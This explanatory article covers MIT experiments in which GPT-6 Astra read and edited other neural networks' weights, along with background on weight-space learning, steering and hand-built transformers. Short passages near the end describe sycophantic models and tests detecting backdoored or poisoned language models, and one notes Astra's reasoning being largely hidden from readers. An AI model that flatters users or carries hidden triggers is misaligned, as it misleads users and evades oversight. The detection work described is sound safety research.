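# GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B: the MIT weight-space programming experiments and what followed

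## Weights, training and the models in the experiment

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) published eight experiments in which OpenAI's large language model GPT-6 Astra worked directly on the insides of other neural networks. In the best-known experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. Qwen's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions roughly tripled. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for the practice of having a language model read and change another network's weights by reasoning about them, without a training loop.

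The work appeared as a research blog post, and Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, described it that way the same day. Other readers, including Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, called it a paper. The MIT team released its logs in a public repository named lm_understand-logs. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, the logs contain every prompt, every reply with a summary of Astra's reasoning, the code Astra ran and its output, the networks, and the evaluation behind each reported number. An audit of all 1,125 of Astra's turns confirmed that it had no tools beyond those each experiment allowed. The edited Qwen is also public, as an exact list of changes, so anyone with the original model can rebuild it.

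### How a network computes and learns

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, which might represent the squares of a game board, and a series of layers transforms it into another list, the network's answer. The weights are the stored numbers that the layers use in this calculation. They stay the same from one input to the next, and together with the layout of the layers they determine what the network does.

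A single layer with two inputs and two outputs needs four weights. Let the weights for the first output be 0.5 and −1, and those for the second −1 and 2. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the layer computes:

- first output: 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 0.5
- second output: (−1) × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1

Most layers then apply a simple nonlinear rule to the result. A common one replaces every negative number with zero, so this layer would output 0.5 and 0. Without such a rule, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can. Running an input through the network from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights.

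Training is the search for good weights, and the usual method is gradient descent. Suppose the first output should have been 1.5. The layer gave 0.5, so the error was −1, and half the squared error (a common measure of how wrong a network is) was 0.5. Calculus gives the slope of that measure for each weight, which here is the error times the input that the weight multiplies. The slope is −1 × 3 = −3 for the weight 0.5, and −1 × 1 = −1 for the weight −1. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.65 and the second from −1 to −0.95. The same input now gives 0.65 × 3 − 0.95 × 1 = 1.0, and half the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Training repeats this for all the weights at once, over a great many examples, without anyone picking the individual values or having to know what each weight is for.

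A direct edit can achieve the same result without calculating slopes. Someone who had worked out that the second input has no bearing on the first output could set the weight −1 to zero, and the output would immediately be 1.5. This takes only one change, but it requires knowing what the weight does, which people rarely know for a trained network. As Franzen pointed out, individual weights need not have clear meanings like those a programmer gives to named functions.

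The smallest networks in the MIT post have the same structure as the toy layer. A plain stack of such layers is called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. One of these networks plays a simple game on a 10-by-10 grid. Code published by Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that its first layer takes five numbers for each square, one of which marks where the player's piece is, for a total of 500 inputs. Each input has a weight for each of 32 outputs, so the layer has 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights.

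The MIT team trained its game-playing networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because a game provides a score but no list of correct moves to compare the network's output with. In PPO, the network plays the game, and gradient descent then makes the moves that led to higher scores than expected more likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour.

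### Inside a transformer

Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 800 million weights arranged as a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Inside Qwen, each token becomes a vector of 1,024 numbers, which 24 layers revise one after another. Videla's *Arithmetic Without Numbers* compares this running vector, called the residual stream, to a shared scratchpad. Each layer adds its result to the vector rather than overwriting it, so every later layer can use that result.

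Each transformer layer has two main parts. The first, attention, lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions in the text. In 18 of Qwen's 24 layers, a mechanism called Gated DeltaNet does this instead, using less computation. The second part works on each position separately. It is also called an MLP, because it is a small multilayer perceptron inside the larger network.

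The last step of this MLP matters most for the Qwen experiment. The MLP first expands the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream into 3,584 intermediate values. Each value responds to some pattern in the vector and is large when the pattern is strong. A table of weights, the output matrix, then converts the 3,584 values back into 1,024 numbers, and the layer adds them to the residual stream:

new vector = old vector + W × a

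Here a is the list of 3,584 intermediate values and W is the output matrix, with 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, or about 3.7 million weights per layer. Each column of W is a vector of 1,024 numbers. When an intermediate value is 2, the MLP adds twice the matching column to the residual stream; when it is zero, that column adds nothing. The columns therefore determine the directions in which the MLP can change the residual stream. A direction here means a fixed set of proportions among the 1,024 numbers. If the columns change, the MLP still responds to the same patterns but adds different vectors. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Astra's edit to Qwen changed output matrices of this kind.

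After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each of roughly 248,000 possible next tokens. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The choice is partly random and depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which sets how often the software picks a lower-scoring token, and presence penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. Two runs on the same question can therefore give different answers, and the same weights can do better or worse under different settings.

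### Astra, Qwen and the three tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 as its new flagship. Latent Space reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow over the next days. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a general-purpose model for computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and office work, and reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. It does not list editing the weights of other networks as a use. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that Astra does more of its thinking in a form that people cannot follow. This limits what readers can learn from the MIT logs about how Astra reached an edit. The logs include all the code it ran and all the weights it changed, but only summaries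 of its reasoning.

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a very small model from a family released in February 2026. Alibaba publishes its weights under an open licence, so outsiders can edit them. Its developers, the Qwen team, recommend it for prototyping, research and further training on particular tasks in the model card, the documentation that accompanies the weights.

By default, the model answers directly. In thinking mode, it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. According to the model card, the 0.8B model is more prone than the larger models in the series to "thinking loops" under the recommended sampling settings, in which it repeats the same lines and may never reach an answer.

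In practice, a loop ends when the answer reaches the token limit, its maximum length. The MIT team set this limit at 32,768 tokens. Qwen recommends that length for most queries and 81,920 tokens for hard problems, such as those from mathematics competitions. An answer cut off at the limit counts as wrong even if the model had solved the problem along the way, so test scores here depend on whether the model stops as well as whether it can solve the problem.

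The team scored Qwen on three standard tests before and after the edit. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from a larger collection of school competition mathematics, covering areas such as algebra, geometry and number theory. GSM8K is easier and consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Both are graded by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than a certain number of words or avoiding commas. Astra's task was to improve Qwen at mathematics, so the IFEval scores show whether the edit also affected a non-mathematical skill.

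### What Astra had to work with

The Qwen edit was the last of the eight experiments. In the first two, Astra had to identify a network from its weights by naming the game it plays or the shape it draws. The shape-drawing networks are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. The third experiment used small transformers that read text one character at a time. Astra had to name the language of the training text and find the "copying heads", the parts of the attention mechanism that continue a sequence that appeared earlier. In the fourth, it repaired a network that drives a simulated car. In the fifth and sixth, it wrote networks from scratch for miniature versions of Atari games and for Go on a 9 by 9 board. In the seventh, it had to pick out the sycophantic model, the one inclined to tell users what they want to hear, from pairs of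 models based on Gemma 3, a small language model from Google.

In some experiments, the prompt contained the weights as plain text, and Astra had to work from them in a single reply. The prompt for the game-naming task, which Willison reproduced, contains the line "You have no tools: no code execution, no calculator, nothing to run." Putting the weights in the prompt is feasible for 17,253 numbers but not for Qwen, whose 800 million weights would take up four billion tokens at five tokens per number. For the larger networks, the team instead gave Astra a Python session, in which it could write programs to analyse the weights and, if the task required it, change them.

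Some experiments also let Astra run the network, within a budget. The budget for the strongest Qwen result was 50 "forward passes", but Franzen reported that each counted pass was a whole batch, which could contain hundreds of practice problems. A single long answer takes thousands of forward passes in the ordinary sense.

The table follows one in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026). Honnibal uses it to argue that the MIT post gives two separate techniques one name. Maier's description of the experiments agrees with Honnibal's table where the two overlap. Experiments 7 and 8 each have a second row because the team ran them under a second condition or on a second model.

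| No. | Astra's task | Network | Weights | Raw weights in the prompt? | Python? | Could it run the network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name the game | MLP trained with PPO | 17,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Name the shape | Diffusion MLP | 24,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Name the training language, find the copying heads | Character-level transformer | 7.2 million | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Repair a car controller | Controller trained with PPO | 172,000 | Yes | No | No, but it saw a recording of one failed attempt |
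| 5 | Write game-playing networks | MLP | 20,000 | No, the weights start at zero | No | No |
| 6 | Write a Go player | 9×9 Go network | 1.5 million | No | Yes | From 0 to 50 passes |
| 7a | Pick out the sycophantic model | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | No |
| 7b | The same | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | On up to 16 texts, seeing only attention patterns |
| 8a | Improve the model's mathematics | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | No | Yes | Up to 50 batches |
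| 8b | The same | Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | No | Yes | Up to 50 batches |

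## Reading and writing weights before November 2026

People had been reading and writing neural network weights for years before the MIT team named the practice. Some trained one network to read or produce the weights of another. Others set every weight of a small network by hand, multiplied a transformer's matrices together to work out what its parts do, or changed a language model's behaviour by editing a single direction in its residual stream. Most of Astra's tasks have a counterpart in this work.

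### Networks that read weights

Researchers can treat the millions of trained networks that now exist as data. In *weight space learning*, a second network takes a network's weights as input and predicts something about that network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to attempts to predict how well a network performs from its weights. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) assembled a "zoo" of very small image classifiers. Simple statistics of the weights explained at least 98% of the variation in accuracy, without the classifiers being run on any images. But *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that predicting one number is much easier than describing what a network has learned.

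Part of the difficulty is that many different sets of weights give exactly the same function. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, the units between input and output. One hidden unit computes r(x₁ − x₂) and the other r(x₂), where r replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network's output is:

2 × r(x₁ − x₂) + 3 × r(x₂)

Swapping the two hidden units switches the rows of the first table of weights, (1, −1) and (0, 1), and changes the output weights from (2, 3) to (3, 2). The output is the same sum with its terms in the other order. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 32 hidden units, the size in the MIT game networks, has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing and still look unrelated when compared number by number. The inputs and outputs keep their places, which makes the weights attached to them easier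 to interpret than those in the middle.

In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) took an image classifier with 1.2 million weights, reset the last 400,000, and retrained it 60,000 times, each time to tell one randomly chosen category of picture from 999 others. Atkinson then trained a transformer with 400 million weights to identify the category from the retrained weights alone. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 47% of the time, against 1% for random guessing. When Atkinson added reordered copies of the classifiers to the transformer's training data, up to 400 for each original, the top-ten figure rose to 86.2%, and the first guess was right 71.3% of the time.

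Atkinson also shuffled the hidden units without moving the weights that belong with them. This scrambles what a classifier does but barely changes the overall statistics of its weights. The transformer did worse but still much better than chance, so it must have relied partly on those statistics.

### Networks that write weights

A hypernetwork outputs weights for another network, the target. To train a hypernetwork, researchers load these weights into the target, run the target on a task, and backpropagate the error through the target to update the hypernetwork by gradient descent. Once trained, the hypernetwork produces new weights in one forward pass.

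Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should generate weights as routinely as it generates images and text. In one of their examples, a hypernetwork generated all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in a single pass. Without any training of its own, the resulting network classified 60% of pictures correctly on a test with ten categories. A more recent generator produced image networks of up to about 200 million weights, one of which came within a few tenths of a percent of a conventionally trained network. There is some doubt about how much of this is new, because the paper also cites a 2026 analysis in which several generators mostly copied or blended the networks in their training data. No generator could yet produce a full set of weights for a frontier model.

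The target can also be a small program. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained a network that takes a prime number p and writes the weights of a second network, which adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by p. The first network was almost perfect on primes from its training and had some success with new ones.

For language models, the nearest thing to a compiler came in July 2026. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, wanted to turn a written description of a task into a small file that a weak model could run offline. The file contains an adapter, a set of extra weights that modifies a model while leaving the original weights alone. Where the model would normally use a matrix W, it uses W + B × A, and the adapter supplies the two thin matrices B and A. The system works in four steps:

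1. A user describes a task, such as deciding whether an email is urgent.
2. An ordinary Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights rewrites the description more clearly and adds a few examples.
3. A second 4-billion-weight model, which the team trained for this job, reads both texts. A small network uses its internal state to choose a blend of matrices learned during training, and the blend becomes the adapter.
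4. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights loads the adapter and carries out the task.

Producing an adapter took about 2.3 seconds. On the team's own benchmark, the small model gave exactly the right output 73.78% of the time with adapters and 9.84% without them. Qwen3-32B, which has more than fifty times as many weights, scored 68.70% from the written description alone. The advantage disappeared on 1,618 user-submitted tasks, where the small model scored 50.68% and the large one 51.85%. Zhang and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-0.8B, which Astra later edited, in place of the 0.6-billion-weight model, and it scored 67.29% on the benchmark.

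The compiler learned which adapters work from 10 million examples, by gradient descent through the small model. It doesn't inspect the small model or reason about its weights. A follow-up paper, *Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026), started from the compiler's adapters and trained each one further on examples of its task.

### Weights set by hand

People can also write weights without any training, provided they can plan the calculation. One neuron is enough for a logical AND, which should give 1 only when both inputs are 1. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, its bias. With both weights set to 1 and the bias to −1, and with negative results replaced by zero, it computes:

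output = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Vogel (2023), in *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, planned an entire small transformer this way in an evening. Its task was to continue the sequence "aabaabaab…", in which the next letter is b if the last two were both a, and otherwise a. Vogel set the attention weights so that each position looks equally at itself and the position before it. Some of these weights are as large as 1,024, which leaves practically no attention for anything else. Other weights turn a into 1 and b into −1, and attention averages the two values:

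- after a, a: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the next letter is b
- after a, b or b, a: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the next letter is a

Every weight in Vogel's transformer has a known purpose.

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, can do some of this work by translating programs in a special-purpose language into transformer weights. Its main purpose is to give interpretability researchers networks whose workings they already know. *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes running into numerical instability with Tracr and setting the weights manually instead.

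Hand-written networks can be much smaller than trained ones. In 2026, Papailiopoulos started a contest for the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The smallest hand-coded entry has 10 distinct weights, and the smallest trained entry has 62. People writing weights by hand can use solutions that gradient descent might not find. Several people built their hand-coded entries with AI systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro, Codex and Claude Code. General-purpose models were therefore already helping to write weights, though the leaderboard doesn't show how much they contributed compared with the people using them.

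### Attention heads that copy

Reading a trained transformer is harder than writing a tiny one, but people can work out the structure of some of its parts. The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each brings back information from earlier in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) showed that where a head looks and what it brings back depend on separate matrices, so researchers can study them one at a time.

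To find out what a head brings back, they multiplied the matrices along the path from a token to the model's prediction:

M = W_U × W_O × W_V × W_E

W_E turns a token into a vector in the residual stream. The head's W_V and W_O determine what it transfers, and W_U turns the resulting vector into scores for the next token. Their product, M, has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which the head raises one token's score when it attends to another. Calculating M doesn't require running the model.

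When a copying head looks at a token, it raises the score of that same token. Imagine a vocabulary of just a and b:

| | Looking at a adds | Looking at b adds | Eigenvalues of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 3 to a, 1 to b | 1 to a, 3 to b | 4 and 2 |
| Other head | 1 to a, 3 to b | 3 to a, 1 to b | 4 and −2 |

In a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries for each head, which is far too many to read, but its eigenvalues summarise it. M scales certain combinations of tokens without changing their proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. One such combination here is "more a, less b". The copying head multiplies it by 2, so seeing a favours predicting a, while the other head multiplies it by −2, so seeing a favours predicting b.

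A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are mostly positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspecting the matrices gave the same result. Elhage and colleagues considered the test strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. Their models also left out MLPs, which had proved much harder to understand.

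In a model with two or more layers, heads can together continue a repeated sequence. An earlier head records which token came before each position. A later one, called an induction head, uses that record to find where the current token last appeared and copies the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text, the next "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. The method for recognising copying had been public for almost five years when Astra had to find such heads in the MIT experiments.

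### Adding and removing a direction

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so people can intervene by adding a vector of their own. If some property of the text corresponds to a direction in the stream, they can shift the model's activations along that direction.

The usual method uses two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. A researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at some layer, averages the vectors for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the residual stream had only two numbers, formal texts might average (5, 2) and informal ones (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction u = (0.6, 0.8).

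In activation steering, the researcher adds a multiple of u to the stream while the model runs. Adding twice u to the vector (1, 2) gives (2.2, 3.6), and the text should come out more formal. Turner and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2023 under the name activation addition, using the difference between just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later versions averaged over many examples, but the averages capture everything that distinguishes the two sets. If the formal texts are also longer, u will partly represent length.

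Removing a direction means subtracting the part of a vector that lies along it. For (1, 2), that part is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 times u, and subtracting it leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along u. To make the change permanent, a researcher can apply the same subtraction to every column of an output matrix W:

new W = W − u × (uᵀW)

After the edit, this MLP can no longer push the stream along u in either direction, though other layers still can. The term uᵀW is a single row with one number for each column, so the change is a rank-one edit, meaning one direction multiplied by one row. In a matrix the size of Qwen3.5-0.8B's, such an edit can alter all 3.7 million weights, yet 1,024 numbers for the direction and 3,584 for the row describe it completely. Researchers have used edits of this kind to delete a learned behaviour from a language model, and Astra's change to Qwen belongs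 to the same family.

### General-purpose models without special training

The closest precedent for a language model reading raw weights appeared in October 2026, a few weeks before the MIT post. Kabra and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model to read transformers of about 2,000 weights each. They first taught it to calculate a transformer's output. When the model had to work through an MLP in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. It reached 99% only after the team split the calculation into five passes and let ordinary code handle the steps between them.

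They then trained a model to answer questions about unusual patterns in weights, and tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, even though its training had included no backdoored networks. It detected 94% of networks with the simplest type of backdoor, but also wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones.

This model had learned from thousands of example networks and received their weights through a purpose-built input layer. Program-as-Weights likewise depended on a specially trained compiler. Vogel and Elhage's team did their own reasoning, and the AI assistants in the addition contest worked with people who could test and correct the results. No one had shown that a general-purpose language model could identify a network from a plain list of its weights, or write a working one in a single reply without running it. In *Replicating and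 Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a November 2026 study from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues knew of no off-the-shelf model that had written such a network from scratch before the MIT experiments.

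## What Astra could read from weights

Four of the eight MIT experiments tested what Astra could find out about a trained network from its weights. Astra named the game each of four networks had learned to play and the shape each of three others drew. It identified the training language of three small transformers and found the attention heads that copy. It couldn't tell a sycophantic language model from a normal one until the team also showed it attention patterns from running the models.

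Maier sorted the eight experiments by the strength of their evidence. The repaired car controller, the networks written from scratch and the edited Qwen are in the stronger group because the team scored each of them on hundreds or thousands of games or questions. The four reading experiments are in the weaker group because each rests on only a few answers, which makes luck hard to rule out. A model that could name only half of all such game networks would still get four out of four one time in 16. Maier singles out the copying heads as a stronger result because the team could compare Astra's answers with measurements.

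### Four games on a labelled grid

The team trained four networks to play simplified versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a 1981 Atari game about crossing a busy road. Astra received the 17,253 weights of one network at a time, as text, with the question "Which game was it trained on?" It had to answer in a single reply without running any code. Willison checked that the four prompts differ only in the weights, so the wording could not have hinted at the answer. Astra named all four games correctly and reported 99% confidence in its Breakout answer.

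The prompt did explain what the five inputs for each square, known as channels, stand for:

- agent, the piece that the network controls
- moving objects
- reward targets
- obstacles
- previous frame, which records what was there one step earlier

A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is going, so the network needs the last channel to follow movement. With 500 inputs for the whole 10-by-10 grid, the total number of weights fits a network with two hidden layers of 32 units each and five possible actions:

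- first layer: 500 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 16,032
- second layer: 32 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 1,056
- output layer: 32 × 5 weights + 5 biases = 165
- total: 16,032 + 1,056 + 165 = 17,253

The inputs follow a fixed order, square by square, so anyone can work out what each one stands for. With rows, columns and channels numbered from zero, channel k of the square in row r and column c is input number 5 × (10r + c) + k. The square in row 8 and column 4 therefore has inputs 420 to 424. Input 420 marks whether the agent is on that square, and input 421 marks whether a moving object is.

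After training, the first layer's weights show which squares the agent visited. If the agent never enters a certain square, the agent input for that square is always zero. The slope for each of the square's 32 weights is an error times that input, so it is also zero, and the weights keep their starting values, which are usually small and random. For squares the agent does visit, training changes the weights, and many grow.

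Suppose a game has a 4-by-4 board and the agent can move only along the bottom row. After training, the overall size of the agent weights for each square might look like this:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The numbers are invented, but the MIT team's explanation of the Breakout answer, as Maier relates it, follows the same logic. The large agent weights lie along the bottom row, so the agent must be a paddle and the game must be Breakout, where a paddle slides from side to side and bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. Pong also has paddles, but they move up and down at the sides of the screen. Astra could plausibly have reached the answer this way, but that is hard to establish because the logs contain only summaries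 of its reasoning.

*What Did Astra See?* (Eam and Skye, 2026) reports that Astra named the Pac-Man network's game and drew a diagram of the maze. Eam and Skye also gave Astra a picture of a playing card as a plain list of colour values, without its width or height. The card measured 100 by 150 pixels, which makes 45,000 values, nearly three times the 16,000 weights in the first layer of a game network. Using no tools except to open the file, Astra correctly guessed that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It was right again when they made the picture 94 pixels wide, a less obvious number to try. Arranging a game network's weights into a 10-by-10 grid with a known layout therefore seems well within its abilities.

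How impressive this is depends partly on the labels in the prompt. If the prompt had not said which inputs represent the agent, a row of large weights at the bottom could have been a floor or a line of targets. Maier thinks the layout reveals a great deal, and Goedecke made it visible as a heatmap with three lines of code. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, also considers the labels an important aid and raises the possibility that a language model recognises a familiar kind of network and fills in the rest from memory.

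To test how much Astra depends on the weights, Goworek and colleagues gave it the same four networks three times each. It named the game correctly in all 12 runs. When they shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, keeping the values but changing their positions, Astra's accuracy fell to chance. So Astra had used the arrangement of the weights, and could not have got its answers from the labels and general knowledge of Atari games. Atkinson's specially trained transformer, by contrast, had relied partly on the overall statistics of the weights.

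The 12 runs still involved only four networks, all playing well-known games, so Goworek and colleagues invented three new games and trained networks to play them. Astra could usually work out where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did. It often named a familiar game even when the mechanics didn't fit. This weakness would not show with Breakout, because once Astra has recognised the paddle, it can describe the ball, the bricks and the aim of the game from what it already knows, whether or not it has found them in the weights.

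### Shapes in the output layer

The three diffusion models in the second experiment have about 24,000 weights each, and each draws one kind of shape. Astra again received the weights as text, without tools, and named all three shapes.

In these networks, the last layer is the easiest to interpret. It has one output for each pixel, so each hidden unit feeding into it has one weight for each pixel. Imagine a network that draws images of 3 by 3 pixels. One hidden unit might have the output weights 0, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 0. Arranged in rows of three, they form a plus sign:

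| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Centre | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When the unit's value is 1, it adds this plus sign to the output, and when its value is 0.5, it adds a fainter one. The output is the sum of all the units' contributions, plus a bias for each pixel. Maier points out that the output weights in the MIT team's networks are already close to pictures of the shape.

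Astra's drawings of the shapes were partly wrong, because it drew outlines and the networks produce filled shapes. A filled circle has the same edge as an outline of a circle, so the mistake didn't affect the name Astra gave the shape. But it suggests that Astra had not worked out the finished image, which would have meant following the values through every layer repeatedly as the network removes the noise. Finding an edge in the last layer's weights would have been enough to name the shape and draw its outline.

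Goworek and colleagues' repeat of the experiment used a circle, a triangle and a square, the first three shapes most people would guess. Astra named them correctly in nine out of nine runs, and its accuracy again fell to chance when the weights were shuffled.

### Languages and copying heads

For the third experiment, the team trained three small character-level transformers on text in different languages. Each had 7.2 million weights, too many to fit in the prompt, so Astra analysed them in Python without running the models on any text.

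Astra had to identify the training language from three candidates, after the team had removed the input and output layers. Those layers would have been the obvious places to look, because each has a separate set of weights for every character, and languages differ in which characters they use and how often. The weights in the remaining layers aren't tied to particular characters. Their hidden units can come in any order, and they have no equivalent of the 500 inputs that made the game networks readable.

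Astra was right in all six attempts, but its stated confidence was only between 0.48 and 0.62. Random guessing among three candidates would justify a confidence of 0.33, so Astra apparently had some evidence, but not much. If those confidences were accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of getting all six right would be between about 1% and 6%:

- at a confidence of 0.48: 0.48⁶ ≈ 0.012
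- at a confidence of 0.62: 0.62⁶ ≈ 0.057

Astra may have been too cautious, or it may have been lucky. The attempts were probably not independent, because there were only three models and Astra would likely follow the same clues in a second attempt on the same model. If the attempts count as only three answers, the chance of this result rises to between 11% and 24%, and luck becomes a reasonable explanation.

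The other task was to find the copying heads. In all three models, Astra listed exactly the heads that the team had identified by measurement. Astra had to decide about every head, so its list was unlikely to match by chance. In a model with 16 heads, two of which copy, a random choice of two would be right one time in 120, and random choices for three such models would all be right less than one time in a million.

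Astra found the heads by multiplying weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done. Takehi and colleagues wrote that they "never mentioned" this method to Astra, so it had to think of the method, write the code, and decide from the results which heads to count. Maier finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that language models read weights "well past what we'd expect from humans", because people invented the technique and it was already well known. The result is good evidence that Astra can do a piece of interpretability research without being told how. It is weaker evidence that Astra understands weights in a way people don't, since Astra used Python to do the multiplication and could use published theory to interpret the product.

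### Picking out a sycophantic model

In the seventh experiment, Astra had to compare two versions of Gemma 3 270M and pick out the sycophantic one. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a sycophantic model is more likely to agree than to mention Canberra. This task is closer to what a safety auditor would want from weight reading than naming a game is, because it concerns how a language model treats its users.

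Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights and Python to analyse them. It had neither of the aids from the earlier experiments, because no labelled input marks a user's opinion the way the agent channel marks a paddle, and there was no standard calculation for sycophancy like the one for copying heads. The tendency to agree could also depend on small differences spread over many of the 270 million weights.

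The team then relaxed the task by letting Astra choose up to 16 texts, have the models run on them, and look at the attention patterns. An attention pattern is a table showing how strongly one attention head attends from each token to each earlier token. Astra could, for example, have compared a text in which a user states a wrong opinion with one in which the user simply asks a question, and checked which model attended more to the opinion. Honnibal notes that Astra couldn't see the models' outputs. A few replies might have been enough to recognise the flatterer without any knowledge of its internals.

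With the attention patterns, Astra picked the right model in three out of three pairs. Each pair offers two choices, so the probability of getting all three right by guessing is:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

Guessing would produce this result one time in eight, so it is weak evidence. It is weaker still because the team introduced the new condition after Astra had failed under the old one, and each added condition is another chance to succeed by luck. Testing more pairs would have settled the question with little extra work, since guessing would get ten out of ten right less than once in a thousand tries.

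Even if the success was real, it required running the models, because attention patterns depend on the text as well as the weights. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that Astra can detect sycophancy by reading weights, and the four failures count against that idea, at least for models of this size.

Other hidden faults may be easier to find. Takehi and colleagues did not test whether Astra could detect backdoors, but Goworek and colleagues tried something similar with small language models. They gave Astra the weights as plain text and did not let it run code. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra picked out a model they had poisoned during its original training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one they had poisoned through later training. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour.

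## Repairing a controller and writing networks from scratch

In experiments 4, 5 and 6, Astra changed or wrote weights. Each score comes from at least a thousand games or driving attempts, but each condition had only one edit or one network, so it is unknown how much the scores would vary if Astra repeated the work.

### A car that needs a run-up

The fourth experiment used Kinetix, a simulator for simple physics puzzles. To reach a blue box, a car must first back up to gain speed, then jump over a red strip. The controller, a 171,664-weight network the team had trained with PPO, drove straight into the ramp and stalled. It failed in all 256 attempts. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, compares this to a local optimum because the network has learned a behavior that small changes don't improve, and reversing seems counterproductive because it moves the car away from the goal.

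Astra received the weights as text, along with a recording of one failed attempt. It changed 3.5% of the weights, or about 6,000 numbers, in a single reply without tools. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts.

According to Kundu, the edit adds a separate path that runs through a few units in each layer. This path takes over until the car has cleared the ramp, then switches off and leaves the driving to the trained network. Suppose that the ramp ends at position 6 and that the car's position, x, is one of the inputs. A hidden unit with a weight of −1 and a bias of 6 computes:

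h = r(6 − x)

As before, r replaces negative numbers with zero. When the car is at position 4, h is 2. If the weight from this unit to one of the actions is 50, the unit adds 100 to that action's score, enough to override trained scores that differ by only 3 or 4. At position 7, h is zero, so the trained scores determine the action, as they did before the edit. These numbers are invented, but they show how an added path can stop affecting a network without being removed.

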